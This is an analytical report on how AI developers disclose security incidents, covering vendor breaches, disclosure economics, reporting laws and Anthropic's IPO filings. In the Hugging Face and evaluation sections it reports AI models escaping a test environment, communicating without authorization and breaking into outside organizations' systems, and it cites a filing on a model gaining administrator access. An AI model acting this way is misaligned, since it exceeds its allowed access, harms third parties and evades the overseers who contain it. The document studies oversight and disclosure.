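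GTG-50020 is a criminal actor, so it is among the attackers that Anthropic claims to withstand. But the standard is about theft of the weights, and GTG-50020 wanted access to a model, which a working login would have given it without the weights leaving Anthropic's servers. Its failure is therefore only weak evidence that the standard works.

An attack like SweetSpecter's, aimed at Anthropic by a state program, would fall between the two lists. It was targeted, since the senders chose their recipients carefully, but its method was old. Anthropic could count blocking such an email as a success against an attacker on its list, but if the email got through, it could point out that it had never claimed to stop targeted state attacks. The examples Anthropic gives, novel attack chains and the compromise of insiders, suggest that it meant to exclude more inventive operations than this one, though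 its wording allows either answer.

The standard excludes insiders who can get access to the systems that process the weights, so a fraudulent job applicant could go from being an attacker it covers to one it excludes after being hired. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the charge that Anthropic quietly dropped a commitment to strong protection against insiders at this level.

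Corporate spies are on the list, but distillation is missing, in this case because none of the six attack routes that Anthropic considered involves querying a model through its public interface.

The exclusion of about ten non-state groups may also be out of date. If undergraduates can use Claude to find a dozen possible zero-days in a month, more than ten groups may soon be able to build attacks that only well-funded teams could manage in 2025. This doesn't prove the number wrong, since finding a flaw is still far from getting through a well-defended network, but it is a reason to recheck it.

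OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing for attackers beyond the 2025 list. Constantin, summarizing the Financial Times, writes that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for jobs that involve watching its own staff. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed training a new base model for more than a month to better protect its weights and other intellectual property from theft. Anthropic is in a close race, so it probably would not have accepted that delay if it thought its existing defenses were good enough for the new model.

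## Looking for the attacks that succeeded and how they became public

When OpenAI described the phishing emails it had stopped in 2024, it left out a successful intrusion from the year before, which the public knew about only because a newspaper had reported it. Omissions like this one suggest that developers rarely disclose the attacks that succeed. If so, a developer's report that it blocked an attack is weak evidence that its security is good.

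Nobody can test this on intrusions that are still secret, but outsiders can look at the successful attacks that became public and ask who noticed each one, who published it and how long that took.

### The 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal forum

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The New York Times reported this in July 2024, citing two unnamed people familiar with the incident. According to The Star's syndicated copy, *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

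The weights were therefore safe, but the hacker reached research secrets. The article says only that the stolen details were about the design of OpenAI's technologies, so it is hard to tell whether the hacker learned a useful training method or read loose speculation.

OpenAI's executives told employees about the breach at a company-wide meeting in April 2023. They also told the board, according to another copy of the same article, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). They did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. The Star's two sources said this was because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and because the executives believed he was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government and so saw no threat to national security.

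The second reason may have made the breach less alarming for the country, but it makes OpenAI's defenses look worse. A private individual would usually fall into OC1 or OC2 on RAND's scale, so if the executives were right about the hacker, a fairly weak attacker beat those defenses. If they were wrong, a foreign government may have been reading the company's research discussions, and OpenAI had not asked the FBI to investigate.

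The breach became public through people who had worked at OpenAI or knew its affairs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager, wrote to the board after the breach, arguing that the company was doing too little to keep the Chinese government and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024, by his account for leaking other information, and he alluded to the breach on a podcast before the Times published the details. An OpenAI spokesperson said that his security concerns had not led to his dismissal and that the company disagreed with many of his later claims. She did not deny the breach in her quoted statement. The Times was suing OpenAI over copyright at the time, so its framing should be treated with care, but the lawsuit is little reason to doubt that the intrusion happened.

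The early 2023 breach is useful mostly as evidence about disclosure. OpenAI knew that someone had stolen research information, but the details did not become public until about fifteen months after it told its own staff. The breach is poor evidence about OpenAI's defenses today because the company has since expanded its security staff and, in August 2025, hired an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years to run corporate security, Constantin reports.

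### The contractors who reached Mythos Preview

In April 2026, an outsider tipped off Anthropic about a problem at its data-labeling vendors, companies whose workers rate and correct a model's answers. Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and had used models outside their assigned work. One of these models was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. According to The Next Web, the access path stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was accessible for roughly two of them. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the path the same day. It published its account on 14 August in its second Risk Report, a periodic assessment of the dangers its models pose.

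Ninety minutes is a fast response, but it doesn't include the weeks before the tip. Anthropic describes the incident as contained, but the contractors used the models, which is apparently what they wanted. They did not, however, take weights, reach customer data or breach the company's core networks. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees with Anthropic that the contractors are unlikely to have used the model for biological weapons, and worries more that someone used it for distillation.

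Someone who had read only about GTG-50020 would overestimate how well Anthropic controlled access to its most sensitive models. Anthropic says the actor never reached the unreleased model it wanted, but in this incident a few contractors reached a restricted model with a single key.

The story probably appeared first in the press. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, and had used it regularly since. They had not used it for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), which also quotes Anthropic as saying it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment. Bloomberg's source supported the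 account with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

Bloomberg's story and the Risk Report describe the same model, the same month and the same kind of entry point. In Bloomberg's story, the users relied on the credentials of a forum member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, whereas in the Risk Report, contractors at data-labeling vendors exploited a flaw. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, places that flaw in a data collection platform. None of these accounts connects the two stories. There is perhaps an 80% chance that they describe one incident, because a journalist and a company could easily describe the same contractors this differently.

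If they are the same incident, Bloomberg published 115 days before Anthropic's own account, and the outside tip may have been a reporter's request for comment. If not, two separate groups got unauthorized access to Anthropic's restricted model at about the same time, which would be worse for the company. Either way, Anthropic's August account added facts missing from the April coverage, including how long the path had been open and how quickly the company had closed it.

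### Breaches at suppliers

SiliconANGLE reports that the forum users worked out where to find the model by combining the contractor's credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training startup. Anthropic's model was therefore exposed through two suppliers, although the company said nothing indicated that its own systems had been affected.

An attacker broke into Mixpanel, whose analytics software OpenAI used on its website for API customers, and exported a file that included customers' names, email addresses and approximate locations. Mixpanel noticed the intrusion on 9 November 2025 and gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November. OpenAI told the public the next day. The file contained no chats, passwords or API keys, but a list of people who build software on OpenAI's models is useful for spear phishing, and OpenAI warned its customers about that risk.

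The vendor that lost its API keys to GTG-50020 belongs here too. The public knows about that theft because Anthropic described it.

In these cases the developer published or confirmed a security incident at another company. Such disclosures are still useful to outsiders, but a developer can more easily announce that a supplier lost a customer list than that an intruder read messages from the developer's own researchers. A long list of supplier incidents is therefore weak evidence of whether the developer would admit a breach of its own network.

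### Hugging Face and the agents that attacked it

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers and researchers, was much quicker to disclose a breach of its own systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reports an intrusion detected earlier that week. Autonomous AI agents had entered through the company's dataset-processing systems, spread to several internal clusters over a weekend, and gained access to some internal datasets and several service credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

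Hugging Face's own monitoring, which used AI to sort through security data, detected the intrusion from a combination of several signals. The company then used an AI model to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

The disclosure included several unflattering details. Hugging Face did not yet know whether the intruder had reached customer data or who was behind the agents. Its listed improvements included faster alerts, so that a serious signal would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Since the agents had spread over a weekend, this suggests the old system had been slower when few people were at work. The company also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, which OpenAI had not done in 2023.

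Hugging Face disclosed this breach in its own post. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) appeared four days later and relied on that post.

Five days after that post, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. Several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which noticed the attack and published it before OpenAI did. OpenAI's later technical report acknowledges that an internal team observed unauthorized communication among the models in late May, about six weeks before the attack, but that nobody escalated it, as US congressman Casar (2026) points out in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive.

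Hugging Face's case shows that a company can detect a serious intrusion and disclose it within days. But Hugging Face is not a frontier developer, and it could hardly have asked all its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution without making the intrusion public. Its openness is therefore only weak evidence of how OpenAI or Anthropic would treat the theft of a research document, which would not require customers to do anything.

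### What Anthropic found when it checked its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check whether its own models had done something similar, and it found that they had. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, models gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three outside organizations. The models were supposed to be attacking fictional targets, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an evaluation partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

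The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, identified all three incidents by the next day, notified the organizations on 27 July and published on 30 July. Two of the organizations had not noticed anything before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

These breaches are relevant to how much a developer notices, although they were not attacks on Anthropic and the company says its internal security played no part in them. They went unnoticed for about three months even though Anthropic had written records of what its models had done, including their reasoning. A human intruder leaves no such record and usually tries to hide.

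The comparison is unfair in one respect, because Anthropic monitored its tests less closely than its other systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts, after the fact. A company-wide security effort had been under way since early April, with roughly 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, but Anthropic admits that this work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. An intruder in its main network might have been easier to spot. Even so, the company had a serious gap in its monitoring during a large effort to improve its defenses.

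Outside experts were harsher. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, reporting for Bloomberg, quote Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker, who called the breaches by both companies' models negligence because neither company initially detected them itself. Gregory Allen, a former US defense official, made the more useful point that Anthropic found the breaches because it started looking for them. Before 23 July, Anthropic could have truthfully said that it knew of no such incident, but that would have been almost no evidence that none had occurred.

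Anthropic may also have missed others, or know of some that it hasn't published. Casar complains that the company did not tell him how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorized environments in the past year, or whether it had told anyone. It also did not say whether anybody had seen unusual activity in the test environments before 23 July. Casar is a critic of the company who wants more regulation-style commitments from it, but the three-month gap he objects to comes from Anthropic's own dates.

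### Who noticed, and who made it public

| Case | What was reached | Who noticed first | Who made it public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal forum, 2023 | Employees' discussions of AI technology | Not stated | The New York Times | About 15 months after OpenAI told its staff |
| Mixpanel, 2025 | Names and email addresses of OpenAI's API customers | Mixpanel | OpenAI | 17 days after Mixpanel noticed |
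| Vendors' contractors, 2026 | Several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview | An outsider, who tipped off Anthropic | Probably Bloomberg, then Anthropic | Several weeks before the tip; about four months from the tip to Anthropic's account |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Internal datasets and service credentials | Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Days |
| Anthropic's tests, 2026 | Systems of three outside organizations | Anthropic, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Anthropic | About three months before discovery, then six days |
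| OpenAI meeting room, reported in 2026 | A room used for meetings | Uncertain | The Financial Times | Uncertain |

The last case is a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room. Constantin, summarizing a Financial Times article of November 2026, lists it among the events that have drawn Silicon Valley's attention to state espionage. The damage depends mainly on how long the device had been there. If a routine sweep found it before the first meeting, OpenAI contained the attack. If it had been transmitting for a year, the attackers learned a great deal, and OpenAI would struggle to work out what, because there is no access log for conversations.

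Apart from the breaches from Anthropic's tests, three cases involve OpenAI's or Anthropic's systems, models or customers and have a known discoverer. In all three, someone outside the two companies noticed first. Mixpanel noticed its own breach, an outsider reported the contractors, and Hugging Face caught OpenAI's agents. Anthropic found the breaches from its tests itself, but only after another company's disclosure gave it a reason to look. OpenAI also recognized the 2024 phishing campaign against it after an outside tip.

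These companies may be bad at detecting intrusions, but the same pattern could appear if they were good at it and kept quiet. Suppose a developer suffers ten intrusions, detects eight of them itself and publishes one. Outsiders detect the other two and publish both. The public then knows of three intrusions, two of which outsiders noticed first, even though the developer detected eight of the ten. An intrusion is harder to keep secret when an outsider knows about it. OpenAI was willing to stay silent about at least one intrusion it knew about, the 2023 breach.

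The same caution applies to developers' reports of success. Anthropic writes in its September 2026 threat report that it disrupted the activity in each case it describes. This is to be expected, since the report covers cases the company had detected, and it provides no evidence about the cases the company missed.

### How candid the 2026 disclosures were

Developers published much more about their failures in 2026 than before, so they do not disclose only the attacks they stopped. But most of these disclosures came when staying silent would have been difficult. OpenAI spoke about its agents after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion and gone to the police. Anthropic's account of the contractors probably came after a Bloomberg story. The Mixpanel breach involved customers' personal data, and companies often have a legal duty to report such breaches.

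Anthropic's disclosure about its tests is harder to attribute to outside pressure. The two victims it had reached had noticed nothing, and no journalist is known to have been asking. Anthropic did have to tell three organizations, any of which could have gone public, and OpenAI's announcement had made the subject less embarrassing. Even so, Anthropic could have notified the organizations privately and hoped they would keep quiet.

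An even better example of candor is a failure that involved no known attacker. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the classifiers also prevented any record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later had a model search the conversations, and staff read the 62 transcripts it flagged that came from neither Anthropic's own teams nor deliberate testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse. As The Next Web reports, Anthropic then raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", and warned that other similar problems probably existed.

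No outsider appears to have known about this gap, so Anthropic could probably have kept it secret. The company deserves credit for publishing it, and doing so makes its other statements somewhat more credible. But a control failure with no known harm is easier to admit than a theft. The table's six cases include none in which OpenAI or Anthropic was the first to report that an intruder had taken something valuable from its own network or offices. The two cases closest to such a theft, the forum breach and the listening device, became public through newspapers. Six cases are too few to prove a rule, and a single voluntary report of such a theft would weaken the claim considerably.

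Even Anthropic's unusually open Risk Report is incomplete. The company had its model Mythos 5 compare a draft with internal records, and published the resulting criticisms. One was that Anthropic had fully redacted an incident that the model rated among the most informative about alignment, when it could have published an abstracted version. thezvi considers the report a moderately good sign about Anthropic overall, provided the company isn't silently leaving out the worst, which is hard to check from outside. Anthropic now plans a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behavior, but that commitment does not cover intrusions by people.

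## Allowing for what firms gain from disclosure and what the law requires

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied how outsiders should interpret a company's silence, focusing mostly on sellers and listed companies. Their answer depends on whether outsiders know that the company has something to report.

### When silence counts as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) argued that sellers can't hide poor quality by keeping quiet. Suppose a security audit gives every company in an industry a score between 0 and 1, with all scores equally common. Companies can publish or withhold their scores, but can't fake them. If customers assume that a silent company is average, they value it at 0.5, so every company with a higher score publishes. The remaining silent companies average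 0.25. Once customers realize this, companies with scores between 0.25 and 0.5 publish too. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only a company with the lowest possible score has nothing to gain by publishing.

Unraveling works because customers know that every company has a score. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) dropped that assumption, and *Disclosure When the Market Is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) developed Dye's model. Suppose each company has no score with probability *q*, and a company without one can't prove it. Companies with bad scores can then avoid being identified by staying silent, because customers can't distinguish them from companies with no score.

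Let *t* be the score below which companies keep quiet. The silent group then consists of companies without a score, which make up a share *q* of the industry and have an average quality of 0.5, and companies hiding a score, which make up a share (1 − *q*)*t* and average *t*/2. Customers value a silent company at the average of the whole group:

(*q* × 1/2 + (1 − *q*)*t* × *t*/2) / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*t*)

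A company with a score of exactly *t* does equally well whether it discloses or hides it, so this value must equal *t*. Solving for *t* gives *t* = √*q* / (1 + √*q*). If *q* is 0.25, *t* is 0.5/1.5, or one third, so the worst third of the companies that have a score hide it. Half of all companies are then silent, and half of those are hiding a score. Customers value every silent company at one third, which is too low for a typical company without a score and too high for every company that is hiding one.

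| Chance of having no score (*q*) | Companies hide scores below | Share of companies that are silent | Share of silent companies that are hiding a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.81 | 0.47 | 90% | 10% |

For an AI developer, the score could be how well it withstood the most serious attack of the year. It has no score if nobody attacked it seriously, or if someone broke in and it never noticed. Companies in general have a substantial chance of missing a break-in. The security company Mandiant reported in *M-Trends 2025* that victims learned of 57% of the intrusions it investigated in 2024 from someone outside, including attackers who wanted a ransom. Outsiders therefore can't conclude from a developer's silence that it did badly, which benefits developers with something to hide.

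The model overrates silent companies in one respect. It treats companies without a score as average, but a company with weak security is probably also worse at noticing intruders. If companies without a score average 0.3 instead of 0.5, and *q* is still 0.25, the threshold falls from 0.33 to about 0.22. Silence then looks worse, so fewer companies choose it.

Developers also face many attacks and can publish some of them. *Disclosures and Asset Returns* (Shin, 2003) models a company that has several projects, publishes its successes and keeps quiet about its failures. Outsiders can't tell a failed project from one whose outcome the company doesn't know yet. Investors allow for this selective disclosure by marking down the projects the company leaves out. That is hard to do for attacks because outsiders don't know how many there were.

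Real readers may also be less suspicious of silence than readers in the models. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which one player saw a secret number and could reveal it or stay silent, and another had to guess it. Players tended to hide low numbers, and the guessers consistently guessed too high when the number was hidden. People who follow AI security are better informed than volunteers in a laboratory game, but they get far less feedback on whether their guesses were right.

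### How investors react to withheld attacks

*Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compares attacks that listed companies disclosed voluntarily with attacks that companies withheld until an outside source discovered them. Share values fell by about 0.7% in the month of discovery for the disclosed attacks and by about 3.6% for the withheld ones. The researchers concluded that managers withhold the more severe attacks, as Dye's model predicts. From the price reactions, they also estimated that managers disclose an attack when investors already see about a 40% chance that one has happened.

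That estimate fits the developers' record in 2026, when most disclosures of failures came after an outsider already knew something. But investors who discover a concealed attack also learn that the company conceals things. Some of the 3.6% may be a penalty for that, so we can't conclude that withheld attacks are five times as harmful.

The withheld attacks in the study are also unusual because somebody later found out about them. Withheld attacks with many victims are more likely to come out, which would make the group look worse than withheld attacks in general. But quiet espionage, which may be the most serious kind of attack for an AI developer, leaves few victims who could notice. Attacks that nobody detected are missing from both groups.

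*Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021) found significant losses for shareholders when attackers took customers' personal financial information, but not after other attacks. Share prices may therefore be a poor guide to the theft of research secrets. *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions* (Foerderer and Schuetz, 2022) found signs that companies announce severe breaches when other news is likely to distract investors, so a small fall in share price may partly reflect the timing of the announcement.

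All three studies are about successful attacks. They support the suspicion that unpublished cases are worse than published ones, but they can't show how many blocked attacks a developer publishes for each break-in it hides.

### Why a developer publishes an attack it blocked

A developer may have good reasons to publish. Other companies can search their mail for the same sender, block the attackers' server and warn the employees most likely to get the next email. Publication also means the attackers have to replace tools that defenders now recognize, and it may prompt other victims to come forward.

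When a firm publishes and what it includes indicate how much these reasons explain. An attacker can replace a server in an afternoon, so Proofpoint's prompt technical details about SweetSpecter were much more useful for stopping the campaign than anything OpenAI could add months later. A description of the attackers' methods stays useful for longer. A report with neither timely technical details nor a description of methods can still reassure customers, but it does little to help other defenders.

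Developers can also warn each other privately. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. A public report has the advantage of reaching smaller companies outside the Forum. It also reaches politicians, and customers who are deciding whom to trust with their data.

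The political audience matters most for disclosures about distillation. The House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party consulted frontier developers during a joint investigation that began in April 2026. They found that much of Chinese AI's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and one group of their recommendations aims to penalize "illicit extraction". Their foreword cites an American developer's September report on the hacking abilities of Zhipu's newest model. The committees did not rely on developers alone, since they had other evidence, including classified briefings and the joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and the FBI. But developers' reports do reach lawmakers, and penalties for Chinese labs would help their American competitors.

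Developers can have these interests and still publish accurate reports. The interests mainly affect which attacks they report. Developers have more reason to disclose a Chinese espionage campaign or a mass distillation effort, which supports their case in Washington, than a lone hacker reading an employee forum, which supports only their critics' case.

Developers may also have good reasons to withhold a report. Explaining how an intruder got in can help the next one, especially before the company has fixed the weakness. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 1983) showed that if publishing is costly, companies withhold middling news as well as bad news. Guilt is therefore harder to infer from silence, and a developer that refuses to describe a blocked attack may just want to keep its controls secret.

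### What the law requires developers to report

Laws could correct for selective disclosure by forcing developers to report their failures too. None of the four most important sets of rules would require a developer to report blocking a phishing email.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule on cybersecurity incidents in July 2023, and it took effect for most listed companies that December. A company must disclose an incident within four business days of concluding that it is material, which means roughly that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must reach that conclusion "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. It must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact, but can leave out technical details that would hinder its response. The US attorney general can allow a delay if disclosure would seriously endanger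 national security or public safety. A company might ask for a delay if, for example, a foreign state stole its model weights.

California's SB 53 has applied to frontier developers since 1 January 2026. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unauthorized access to model weights, or their theft, counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an intruder copied a company's best model and nobody was hurt as a result, the company would have no duty to report it under this part of the law. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, although the office is due to publish anonymized summaries once a year from 2027.

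**New York's RAISE Act.** Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025, but it takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 developers don't yet have to report incidents under it. The legislature amended it to follow California's law closely, including most of its definitions, but its reporting deadline is shorter, at 72 hours. The act won't require developers to report a theft that falls outside its definition of a reportable incident.

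The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, but Meta refused. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Signatories of the code's safety and security chapter agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, including the theft of its weights, within five days of learning of it. The report goes to the EU's AI Office, not to the public. It should include related patterns, such as data on near misses, so it can cover blocked attacks, but only alongside one that succeeded.

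The differences are easier to see with hypothetical cases. The table assumes a developer that the rules cover and that knows what happened.

| Event | SEC rule | California | New York, from 2027 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter blocks a phishing email | No report | No report | No report | No report |
| Intruder copies research discussions | Public report if material | No report | Probably no report | Unclear |
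| Intruder copies model weights, no known injuries | Almost certainly a public report | No report | Probably no report | Confidential report within five days |

OpenAI's 2023 breach would fall into the middle row. OpenAI was a private company, but a listed company that suffered the same breach could still decide that the theft of some research discussions wasn't material. Personal data laws wouldn't apply either unless the intruder had also reached information about individuals.

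Exempting blocked emails makes sense because a large company rejects so many that regulators would get more reports than they could handle. But the exemption leaves developers free to choose which blocked attacks to publish, while their failures are reported mostly in confidence. A regulator might soon be able to compare the published successes with the reported failures, but everyone else will still see a selected sample.

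Each of these duties also depends on what the company knows. In the audit model, a perfectly enforced law would make every company with a score publish it, so only companies without one would stay silent. Applied to breaches, such a law would stop companies from hiding intrusions they knew about, but a silent company could still have missed an intruder without breaking the law. A developer might even prefer not to look too hard for intruders, though this would be a large risk, because an undetected intruder can keep stealing.

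Anthropic has asked for stricter rules than California's. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes that developers report any theft of a covered model's weights within 15 days, even if nobody is hurt. The deadline would also start if they learned facts that made a theft reasonable to suspect, so developers would have less to gain by avoiding a firm conclusion. They would have to test their defenses regularly and tell a government agency what kinds of problems they found, and they would face penalties for materially misleading statements about their compliance.

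The framework is some evidence of good faith, because a company that wanted only flattering publicity would be unlikely to propose it. But the incident reports would be exempt from public records laws, and the definition covers weights but not research secrets. The framework also proposes a channel for telling the agency and other developers about distillation attacks and how to prevent them, but no equivalent for attempted break-ins. Government action would benefit Anthropic most on distillation, though a shared channel would also be useful to defenders.

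### What changed when Anthropic became a listed company

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the company raised a record $81.3 billion. The SEC's incident rule now applies to Anthropic, so the company would almost certainly have to tell the public if an intruder took its weights. It had no such duty under that rule in October, before its shares were listed.

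Rules like this can lead companies to admit successful attacks. In January 2024, a month after the SEC's rule took effect, Microsoft reported that a Russian state-sponsored group had broken into its corporate email and taken messages from accounts, including those of senior leaders. Microsoft said the intrusion had no material impact on its operations, so it may have disclosed more than the rule required. It disclosed the attack within about a week of detecting it, and added in March that the group had also accessed some of its source code.

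Listing its shares also gives Anthropic new reasons to keep quiet about attacks. If its shares reacted like those in the study by Amir and colleagues, a disclosed attack would cost shareholders about $10 billion, and a concealed attack that later came out would cost them about $54 billion. These figures are only illustrations, since the study covered more ordinary companies and attacks. The larger loss is a deterrent to concealment, but a company that expects never to be found out would still be tempted to conceal an attack because it would avoid both losses.

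A company's size makes the legal threshold for disclosure harder to predict. A loss of $1 billion would be less than a tenth of a percent of Anthropic's value. Courts and the SEC don't judge materiality by money alone, so the company couldn't dismiss the theft of a valuable training method just because the loss was relatively small. But it would have to estimate the value of something with no market price, probably without knowing who took it, and honest executives could disagree about the estimate.

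New shareholders will have limited power to demand more openness. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and an independent trust can elect a majority of the directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must weigh the public interest alongside its shareholders' profits. This gives its directors more freedom to disclose something that hurts the share price, but doesn't require them to report particular incidents.

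Shareholders can still sue over misleading statements, as they could before the listing, but there are now many more of them and a public share price to calculate their losses from. Anthropic therefore has stronger legal reasons to be careful when it describes a blocked attack. It may respond by writing more accurately, or by replacing specific claims with vague ones that nobody can disprove.

### Risk factors and attacks that have already happened

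A company selling shares to the public has to list its main risks in its S-1. Anthropic's list takes up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The extra length is weak evidence of extra danger, because a warning helps the company defend itself if investors later sue, and its lawyers therefore have good reason to include every risk they can think of.

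Risk factors usually describe what "could" happen. CBS News reports that Anthropic's filing includes warnings that hackers could gain access to information about its models and that outsiders could pressure employees to share sensitive data. A company that has never had a breach can truthfully write this, and so, in a narrow sense, can one that had a breach last month. Investors are likely to assume there has been no breach, so such warnings can mislead them even when literally true.

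In October 2024, the SEC brought cases over such wording against four customers of SolarWinds, which makes network software. Attackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in SolarWinds' software updates and used it to get into its customers' systems. The SEC said the four companies had played down what they knew.

| Company | What it knew, according to the SEC | What it told investors | Penalty |
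|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | Two intrusions linked to the hack, with gigabytes of data taken | Described the risk of such attacks as hypothetical | $4 million |
| Avaya | The intruder had accessed at least 145 files in cloud storage as well as email | Reported access to a "limited number" of emails | $1 million |
| Check Point | An intrusion had occurred | Described intrusions and their risks in generic terms | $995,000 |
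| Mimecast | What kind of code the intruder had taken, and how many encrypted credentials it had accessed | Reported the attack without those details | $990,000 |

Avaya's case is closer than Unisys's to a developer's report of a contained attack, though Unisys shows the problem with "could" more clearly. Avaya's statement about the emails was accurate but left out the files, which readers had no way of knowing about. A developer can mislead readers in the same way by writing that an intruder reached "a small number of accounts" without saying what those accounts gave access to.

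All four companies settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no court tested them. Two of the five commissioners dissented, arguing that the missing details weren't material. In the SEC's separate case against SolarWinds itself, a judge in July 2024 dismissed the claims about its risk factors, finding that the company had warned investors clearly enough. He let the SEC pursue its claim that a security statement on SolarWinds' website falsely described the company's password and access controls. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025.

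Shareholders have had more success with the argument. In 2023, a federal appeals court let them sue Facebook for describing the misuse of user data as a possibility after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already misused the data. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question. A listed company therefore takes a legal risk if it writes that something "could" happen when it already has, but outsiders can't assume that the law always prevents such wording.

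Anthropic's filing both reports things that have happened and warns of things that may happen. NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* reports that the company disclosed that four of its models had hacked into other organizations' systems. In one case, a model gained administrator access, changed settings and read somebody's private information. NDTV Profit paraphrases a warning that the company's safeguards against misuse may be "inadvertently disabled". This had already happened to the biological-weapons classifiers, which had been off for part of Anthropic's traffic for almost a year. Anthropic had published that lapse in August, and the filing may mention it elsewhere in its 93 pages of risks, so the example doesn't prove that the company misled anyone. But it does show that a reader can't tell from the word "may" whether something has already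 happened.

The statements about the past are more useful because Anthropic could face legal claims if they were false. But Anthropic had already published accounts of model break-ins and of the Chinese espionage campaign that used Claude. The filing's newer security information includes a precaution (the delayed training run) and attempts by job applicants with false identities, but Anthropic does not admit in either case that anyone stole something from it.

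The absence of such an admission is some evidence that no serious theft occurred, since leaving out a known theft of weights would expose Anthropic and its directors to enormous lawsuits. It is weaker evidence about smaller thefts, which the company might consider immaterial, and it can't rule out thefts that Anthropic never detected.

Outsiders can check how the wording of a risk disclosure changed between drafts. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) explains that SEC staff may ask a company to expand its discussion of risks while they review its drafts. Anthropic submitted its first draft confidentially on 1 June, amended it five times before filing publicly on 26 October, and amended it again on 2 November. If an early draft has "may be targeted" where a later one has "have been targeted", the company may have learned of an attack, its lawyers may have become more cautious, or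 the SEC may have asked a question. The SEC normally publishes its letters to a company no sooner than 20 business days after the registration takes effect, which for Anthropic means mid-December 2026 at the earliest.

The S-1 form doesn't require the cybersecurity section that listed companies must include in their annual reports. Anthropic's first annual report is due by the end of March 2027. In it, the company will have to describe how it manages cybersecurity risks and state whether any of them, including those from previous incidents, have materially affected it or are reasonably likely to.

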